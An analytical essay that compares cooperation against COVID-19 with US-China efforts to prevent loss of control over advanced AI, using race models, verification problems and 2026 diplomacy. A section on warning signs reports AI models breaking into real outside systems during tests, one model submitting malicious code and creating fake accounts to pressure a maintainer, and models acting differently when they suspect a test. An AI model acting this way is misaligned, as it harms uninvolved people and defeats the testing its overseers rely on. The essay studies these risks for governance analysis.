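Fear of being left behind may have drawn rich countries away from COVAX, and it could also drive a race to build advanced AI. But unlike a pandemic, an AI threat would come from something companies build because they expect to gain from it. That changes what states would have to give up to prevent a disaster and which states would have to agree.

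A shared AI threat could take more than one form. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, the result would be another pandemic, with the same cooperation problems as in 2020 and perhaps worse ones. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, is much less like a pandemic. The table compares COVID-19 mainly with loss of control.

| | COVID-19 | Loss of control over advanced AI |
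|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard also a prize? | No | Yes, the same systems promise wealth and military power |
| Who creates it? | Nature, or someone by accident | A few companies in a few states |
| Do borders help? | To some extent | Hardly, because software crosses them easily |
| Is the harm already visible? | Yes, within weeks | Only in small incidents |
| Can others check compliance? | Often, since traders and travellers notice bans | Partly, since data centres are visible but their work is not |
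| How many must agree? | Nearly 200 states | For now, perhaps two states and a handful of companies |
| Can failure be repaired? | Partly, with vaccines and later chances to cooperate | Perhaps not at all |

### A danger that states want to build

No government wanted to keep the coronavirus, but preventing an AI disaster may mean giving up, or at least postponing, a technology that governments want very much. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. The IMF's vaccination plan was expected to yield about $9 trillion in total, yet rich countries did not fully fund it.

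Cooperation against an AI threat is easier in one way, because the danger comes from systems that people choose to build. An AI system cannot harm anyone if nobody builds it, whereas governments can make new viruses less likely but cannot rule them out.

Borders may also matter less against an AI threat than they did in 2020. No state could expect to shut out an AI system that had escaped human control, whereas Norrlöf thought states might hope to shut out a virus. Each state therefore has a stronger motive to prevent such an escape, if it believes the danger is real. The danger is harder to believe in than COVID-19 was in 2020, when full hospitals persuaded governments that had ignored the WHO's warnings.

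Whether states can repair a failure affects both the damage and their cooperation. Britain and the EU had months to respond to each other's vaccine policies. A state that loses a race to a decisive technology, or loses control of it, may not get a second chance. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, as the end of the game. In their model, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

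### Who has to hold back?

Restraint in AI resembles a weakest-link good, because if one developer builds a system that nobody can control, the others' caution does not help. But only the restraint of those able to build such a system matters, so the problem is much smaller than disease control. If five developers each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that none fails is 95%, compared with 14% for the 193 countries in the earlier example.

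The computing power needed for advanced AI is highly concentrated. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei can make. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the American chip designer Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies a total advantage of roughly 200 to 1. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 to 1 but its advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 to 1, which would leave a total advantage of about 100 to 1. The gap between the United States and China is smaller, because Nvidia also sells to other countries and Huawei is not China's only source of chips.

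Individual sites also differ greatly in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

AI models' abilities are much less concentrated than the chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's permission. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. These comparisons cover only released models, so the lag behind leading companies' strongest internal systems is probably longer.

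A pause by the leading companies alone might therefore delay others from gaining a dangerous ability by only a few months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. But catching up is easier than overtaking, and followers who learn from the leaders' work might slow down if the leaders stopped. The chip gap would then matter more, because developers with less computing power would have to advance on their own.

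Safety research is closer to a best-effort good. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to control powerful systems, every developer can use it. A rich country could have reason to pay for this work on its own, as the United States did for vaccine development. But developers also have to apply the method, and if it makes their systems slower or more expensive, applying it is another form of restraint. During COVID-19, governments paid for vaccine research more readily than they shared doses.

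### A race between two states

The size of the danger determines what kind of game two rival states are playing. Suppose each can either hold back or race to build a powerful AI system. If both hold back, each gets 5. If one races alone and there is no disaster, it gets 20 and the other loses 10. If both race and there is no disaster, neither gets ahead and each gets 5. A disaster costs each state 100, whoever caused it.

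Now suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. A state that races alone gets 20 nine times out of ten and loses 100 the other time, for an average of 18 − 10 = 8. The next table gives the average result for one state at this level of risk and at a higher one.

| What the two states do | Risk of 10% if one races, 15% if both do | Risk of 20% if one races, 25% if both do |
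|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 8 | −4 |
| Only the rival races | −19 | −28 |
| Both race | −10.75 | −21.25 |

At the lower risk, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and −10.75 instead of −19 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and each loses 10.75 on average, although each would gain 5 if both held back.

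At the higher risk, a state holds back if it expects its rival to do so, because 5 is better than −4. It still races if it expects the rival to race, because −21.25 is better than −28. The higher risk has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even though the payoffs for winning, losing and disaster are unchanged.

The situation becomes an assurance game when the risk from one state racing alone reaches 12.5%. If a second racer always adds 5 percentage points, it remains an assurance game until the risk from a lone racer reaches 65%. Above that, it becomes a harmony game, in which each state holds back regardless of what the other does.

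The trust an assurance game requires also depends on the risk. At risks of 20% and 25%, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 43% likely to do the same. At 15% and 20%, it needs to be more than 71% sure.

States act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. Suppose one state believes the lower pair of risks and the other believes the higher pair. The less worried state races, and if the more worried one knows this, it races too, even though it would have preferred a mutual halt. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race.

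Experts' estimates of the risk vary across roughly the range that matters in this example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. But the 12.5% threshold depends on invented payoffs, and the surveys did not measure how much of the danger researchers expected to come from racing.

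### What published models add

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reach the same result with a more general model. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either rushes. A careful country has a chance *x*, below 0.5, of beating one that rushes. Rushing against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before the cost *c*. If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, careful development by both sides is stable. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 12, so cooperation is possible if *c* is above 12.

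*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing already implies an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. That case assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. If both are true, a race would bring a serious danger of war between great powers as well as loss of control, so states should prefer not to race. The argument is weaker for governments that accept the military advantage but doubt the danger of losing control.

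Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. In their model of a winner-takes-all race where small advantages matter a lot, two evenly matched states both race if the harm is below about 1.6 times that value. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it expects the other to, and above 8.9 times each will pause whatever the other does. When success depends more on luck, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to win the race.

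The result is less hopeful when the race is uneven. As the gap widens, the leader becomes willing to pause even if a catastrophe would do little harm, because it expects to win anyway. A state far behind pauses only if the harm is above about 4.2 on the model's scale, since taking risks is its best chance of catching up. China could be in this position if the chip gap determines who is ahead, though the short lag of its AI models suggests a closer race. The pause in this model is also weaker than a ban, because two states that both pause can still develop superintelligence, though with full precautions.

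*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each state chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Safety runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that the winner deploys the technology without a disaster. In the extreme case where the faster state always wins and both know the exact gap between them, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the states, capped at 1. With enmity at 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, or a 50% risk of disaster. Halving the lead raises the risk to 75%.

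The race is also more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. In the version where neither state knows its own strength, giving both states' precautions equal weight can reduce the level of safety each one chooses by 40% when enmity is 0.8. A state that takes more care lowers its own chance of winning, while its rival shares the benefit of the added safety. This is free riding, and it makes AI safety look more like the effort to reduce infections.

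A larger lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to manage it. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits to deploy it until it has caught up. But between bitter enemies, a wide gap raises the danger, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this research. All these models treat a state as one player, although the companies developing AI compete with one another within the same country.

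### Can anyone check?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared fear of a disaster will not produce cooperation unless each country can verify what the other is doing.

The heads of two AI companies have described the problem in similar terms. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. The exchange is weak evidence of what either company would do, because these statements don't commit them to stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and models two firms that may each stop for good.

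If each firm in this model can see immediately when the other stops, both stop once the danger outweighs the profit from going further. If detection is too slow, a firm that stops gives its rival a long head start, so both may keep going until disaster is certain. Doubts about whether the rival is rational can have the same effect. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. At a middling level of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent the firms from stopping early, even though a larger improvement would make an early stop possible again.

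Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading system gets further ahead of that knowledge. Firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge catches up. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its strongest systems until it releases them, because it can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Both models are about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest that they may also apply to the United States and China.

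Outsiders can see some AI activity. Epoch AI based its estimate for Huawei's site partly on satellite images and cooling equipment, and a foreign government with its own satellites could presumably do at least as well. But satellite images don't show whether the chips in a building are being used to train a dangerous new system or to answer customers' questions. Checking that would require access to the chips, the records or the staff, which a state may refuse for fear of espionage. The WHO faced a similar problem because China controlled access to Wuhan, but it was seeking information about a disease, not a rival's most valuable technology.

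Early reporting of an outbreak almost always helps other countries prepare, but news about AI progress can lead a rival to speed up its own work. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of each side's abilities makes an AI race more dangerous when the states are close in ability, hostile, and confident that a small lead will decide the race. Otherwise it often makes the race safer, because a state that knows it is far behind may stop trying to win.

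Knowing how advanced a rival is can calm a race or speed it up. The Soviet Union put the first satellite in orbit in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. Also in October 1957, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officers believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Inspections would have calmed the missile race, but the satellite race began with information that was public and correct. An AI agreement would therefore work better if each side could confirm that the other was keeping to agreed limits without learning exactly how advanced the other's systems were.

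### Would gradual progress give enough warning?

Governments may have time to learn if AI improves gradually. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna considered this in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She used a definition of slow takeoff in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. People would then live with less advanced AI for some time before the most powerful systems arrived, so they could learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem.

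Krakovna argued that governments had all three advantages before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had experience of SARS, but its lessons did not transfer well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. Many people still dismissed the disease as no worse than flu in March 2020. She concluded that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

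One reader of the post objected that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had years to respond to AI. The same reader expected the causes of AI failures to stay much the same as systems grew more powerful, so that lessons from weaker systems would carry over. This reader also thought the pandemic had brought many new problems, but conceded that governments had failed at familiar ones too. Another reader thought the virus had appeared so suddenly that it resembled a fast takeoff.

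Krakovna replied that if AI advances over months, the better parallel is the emergency response of 2020, and if it advances over years, the better parallel is the lack of preparation before 2020. That answers much of the objection about time, because governments had years of warnings about pandemics and still did not stockpile enough masks. Other readers were more pessimistic. One expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, with some people defending dangerous systems against attempts to restrain them.

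A later addition to the post was slightly more hopeful. Governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so practice seemed to help, at least with threats similar to ones they had already faced. Institutions might learn from small AI disasters in the same way. But some of the faster responses were still poor. Canada and Britain, for example, banned travellers over Omicron when it was already spreading at home.

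Possible warning signs of this kind appeared in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

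A case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, makes it harder to dismiss such incidents as mistakes by the testers. In July a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they do not suspect a test.

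The companies reacted fairly quickly. In September Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several rival American companies soon supported the idea, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts. But they only made statements, and the incidents may not have been the main reason. All the incidents involved American companies' models. If Chinese officials see them as evidence of American carelessness rather than of a danger in their own systems, the two governments could draw different conclusions about the risk. In the two-state example, one unworried government is enough to start a race.

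## Which explanations predict a similar failure against a shared AI threat?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to start telling each other about AI incidents. Their next steps are an early test of the explanations for weak cooperation against COVID-19 because, as in 2020, Trump is president, the two powers are rivals, and no international body can give either of them orders.

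### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China began talks on AI under Biden. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 without announcing an agreement, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of safety talks in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

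On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced a proposal for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The talks did not cover American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that month's trade consultations had included the first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks were therefore tied to bargaining over tariffs from the start.

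After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November" and China's State Council promised one "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement still called it AI.

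It is unclear whether officials held the November round as a separate meeting. The governments had not announced a date for one by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump,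 calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

None of this has required much sacrifice yet. Generals in both countries presumably want to keep control of their own forces, so keeping the military promise largely serves each side's own interests. Neither side has said how it would check the other's compliance. Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but public accounts of the meeting do not establish that they did.

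The incident channel could require more of the governments, because using it may mean admitting a failure and revealing something about their systems. But they have not said publicly which incidents count, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

### A leader with more power than in 2020

The United States is better placed to lead on AI than it was on health. American companies have the strongest models, and other countries want Nvidia's chips. In Snidal's terms, Washington could act as a coercive hegemon by allowing chip sales only to developers that accept safety tests.

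So far the United States has mainly used chip controls to protect its lead. Hours before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). In Shenzhen he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026)).

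Hegemonic stability theory predicts that if this continues, the world will get little organised restraint on AI. Several other rich governments could together replace American money at the WHO, but they cannot stop American companies from building a dangerous system. The United States cannot provide that restraint alone either, because the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. It would have to persuade or pressure China to take part.

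The theory could not explain why a capable state refused to lead in 2020. With AI, the reason is more obvious, because the country that is ahead could lose its advantage. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that Trump has resisted calls to slow down on the grounds that this would help China catch up. This fits Roussel and colleagues' model if the gap is narrow, since a country far ahead would be more willing to pause.

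China has again offered some leadership. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025 China also proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Much like its bid for influence at the WHO, these proposals require little sacrifice from China. Limiting its own companies' open-weight models would be a better sign of leadership because it would require a real sacrifice. China uses these models to win friends abroad, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

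### Populism could push either way

Pevehouse's second mechanism would predict Trump's hostility to global rules, since populists dislike handing authority to unelected officials. His deal with Xi also fits Copelovitch and Pevehouse's expectation that populists will cooperate through bilateral deals that leave them in control, because neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel gives any power to international staff. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Depending on the two leaders is also the weakness of such a deal, because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

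Changes of president have affected American policy towards international bodies more than policy towards China. Biden's government signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in 2024 and helped set up a network of national AI safety institutes. Trump's government refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but so did Britain's, which was not populist. Biden also imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, so the technological contest with China did not require a populist government.

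Distrust of experts may also matter less than it did in 2020, because the public shares many of the experts' worries. In October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

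A populist could easily turn that worry against the companies. Lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas a pause in training the largest models would first affect a few very rich firms, which are easy to portray as a corrupt elite. Populism has no fixed position on technology, so we can predict populist resistance to international inspectors more confidently than resistance to limits on AI. It is also easy to support limits in a poll, and voters might feel differently about a pause if they believed they would lose jobs or China would get ahead.

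### A lead worth fighting for

Fear of relative gains should hinder cooperation against a shared AI threat more than it did in the pandemic. Powell's test is whether a rival could later use its gains to do harm. Masks and vaccines gave a rival little it could use that way, but a large lead in AI could bring better weapons and cyberattacks as well as wealth. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump said in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Even when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown that month, he warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

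Grieco's formula helps explain why the two governments could agree on an incident channel but not a joint pause. Suppose a pause is worth 5 units to each country because it spares them dangers, and another 4 to China because it gives China time to catch up. The United States values the pause at 5 − 4*k*, where *k* is the weight it puts on the gap between China's gain and its own, and refuses if *k* is above 1.25. An incident channel worth 1 to each country benefits both equally, so the United States accepts it whatever *k* is.

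The same arithmetic suggests that a pause would be more acceptable to the United States if American chip controls stayed in force during it. If the controls made the chance to catch up worth only 1 to China, the United States would refuse only if *k* was above 5. China would gain less, but under the formula it would still prefer the pause to no deal.

American policy in November 2026 separated competition from cooperation roughly where a government worried about relative gains would. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also insisted that the promise to keep humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

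However, the United States still licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, so it evidently weighs commercial interests as well as the gap with China. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China developed its own chips. China may be giving up useful computing power now to avoid depending on a rival later, which is closer to what realists would expect.

A refusal to slow down is also weak evidence that a government is concerned about relative gains, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger could refuse too, as in the earlier example of a race between two states. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to observe a government that was convinced disaster was likely. If it still refused an equal and verifiable pause because its rival might benefit more, relative gains would be the better explanation.

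### Whose incident is it?

An AI incident may have no obvious country of origin, unlike a virus first found in China. A company in one country might build the model, a criminal in a second might run it, and the victims might live in a third.

American politicians had little chance to blame China for the incidents of 2026, because most of them involved American models. In June, for example, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, OpenAI disclosed, according to EconoTimes. Voters angry about such a case would probably blame the company or the officials who failed to regulate it, which could lead to stricter domestic rules rather than a dispute with another country.

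A Chinese open-weight model would be a much easier target. If criminals used one to attack American hospitals, politicians could blame China even if the developer knew nothing about it. Bessent has already spoken of Chinese models in cyberattacks. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) found that each country saw the other as the problem. Blame avoidance therefore predicts that cooperation will depend heavily on where the first really damaging system comes from.

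The incident channel might help, because a quick private explanation could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for what deserves an alert and no common understanding of how to respond. Fear of blame may also discourage governments from sending alerts, because a leader looking for a scapegoat could publish one and present it as an admission of guilt.

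Governments will probably be more honest about incidents they cannot hide. A foreign victim may discover a break-in anyway, so a government that stays silent risks a worse scandal later. But outsiders may never learn that a model tried to escape control inside a company's laboratory, even though that may be the warning other developers need most.

Relations between the US and China are friendly for now. Bessent said that spying allegations connected with Nvidia did not come up in Shenzhen, although they would have given Trump an easy opportunity to criticize China. But Trump's politeness to China in January 2020 did not last, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Friendliness in November is therefore poor evidence of how either leader would react to a disaster.

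### No WHO for AI

No international body receives compulsory reports about AI from nearly every government or can declare an AI emergency, as the WHO does for disease. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other fields to ask whether one central body would be better than many. A central body could have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and make forum shopping harder. It could also be slow and brittle, and a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being, and advised watching whether the separate bodies would organise themselves or prove inadequate.

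Governments have since added several more initiatives.

| Initiative | Part played by the United States | Part played by China | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty (2024) | Signed under Biden | None | Legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Founding member | Not a founding member | Shared work on testing |
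| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | UN member, but opposed to global regulation | Supports the UN as the main channel | Assessments and discussion |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Takes part | Takes part | Talks and alerts |
| Paris Call (2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Voluntary promises on testing and alerts |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how far willing governments can get without the two main powers. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. Because only some of the leading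 developers signed, the Call cannot protect anyone from the least careful one, though it may make testing more common.

Overlap could be useful for alerts. An American company that signed the Call might warn the other signatories about an incident even if the US government was slow to tell the Chinese government. Because either route could spread the news, the arrangement is more like two vaccine buyers that can replace each other than like the chain of agencies behind COVAX. It would work badly if companies and governments each assumed that the other had already sent the warning.

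Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Pandemic Agreement has taken far longer than a year. A short AI agreement might be quicker, since only a few states would have to change what their developers do. But a framework without American support would leave out most of the strongest models, and Trump gave his Shenzhen speech four days before Guterres's request.

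Better institutions would help most if the two powers are in an assurance game, meaning that each would cooperate if it were confident the other would too. Inspectors could then provide that confidence. A government that would rather race will refuse the inspectors or ignore them. If the institutions are weak, that may be deliberate, as with the WHO.

The incident channel offers a smaller test. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested that China and the United States first define a serious risk, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would go further than the International Health Regulations do. The commentary also called for giving more countries a voice, which the US government may like less.

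### Grounds for a better result

Fewer actors have to agree on AI than in a pandemic, which by Oye's reasoning should make cooperation easier. But Snidal's proof that relative gains matter little applies to large groups. Having few actors therefore makes an AI agreement easier to monitor but also makes each side worry more about the other's share of the gains.

A shared danger has brought rivals together before. In 1963, within a year of nearly going to war over missiles in Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to tell from earthquakes. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, which is close to what the AI channel is meant to do.

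These precedents support modest hopes. The hotline made the nuclear arms race safer but didn't end it, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing into the 1980s. Verification also mattered. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. An agreement to limit AI training would resemble that convention more than the test ban unless someone finds a way to see what data centres are doing.

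Rivals could work on that problem together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines when joint research might advance dangerous abilities, leak sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and shared protocols to be suitable areas for cooperation. Both sides need to trust a verification method before they can rely on it, which is a good reason to develop it jointly. Cooperation is harder on research that makes models more capable as well as safer, because it could strengthen a rival.

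Governments also have selfish reasons to keep talking. According to Chow, former American officials argue that the dialogue could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too and may say less as a result. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

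Governments' habit of putting their own voters first explained much of the failure to share vaccines, but it is less of an obstacle to AI safety. A government that publishes a way to control dangerous systems still has it, and its own people benefit if foreign developers use it. Slowing AI development is more like giving away vaccine, because the country would give up growth or military strength, but its people would also be among the main beneficiaries if a disaster was likely. Governments might therefore accept a pause if their voters feared AI more than they feared falling behind.

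Cooperation on AI therefore seems likely to be uneven, as it was against COVID-19. Concern over relative gains and the lack of a willing leader are the strongest reasons to expect failure on binding limits, but neither rules out alerts or joint work on verification. Populism mainly affects the form of any deal, and blame matters most after a disaster.

| Explanation | Fit to AI | Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
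|---|---|---|---|
| No leading power | Strong: the United States can lead but opposes robust regulation | No effective common limits while it refuses | Other states secure effective limits on leading developers, including American ones, without Washington's leadership |
| Nationalist-populism | Partial: Trump rejects global rules, but public worry could push a populist towards restraint | Bilateral deals, with no authority for international inspectors | A populist US government accepts binding inspections by an international body |
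| Relative gains | Strong: an AI lead can become military power, and there are two main rivals | Agreement only where the balance of power hardly changes, whoever is president | The leading state knowingly accepts a pause that lets its rival catch up |
| Blame avoidance | Conditional: it needs an incident that leaders can pin on foreigners | A damaging incident traced to a rival's system brings accusations and halts joint work | Leaders under attack at home respond to such an incident with closer cooperation |
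| Weak or scattered institutions | Conditional: it matters most if both powers would stop once reassured | A trusted way to verify limits leads to mutual restraint | Both powers accept that verification works, say they want restraint, and race anyway |
| Home-first accountability | Mixed: safety methods are easy to share, but slowing down is costly at home | Ready sharing of safety methods, and a pause only if voters fear AI more than falling behind | Governments accept a costly pause that most of their own voters oppose |
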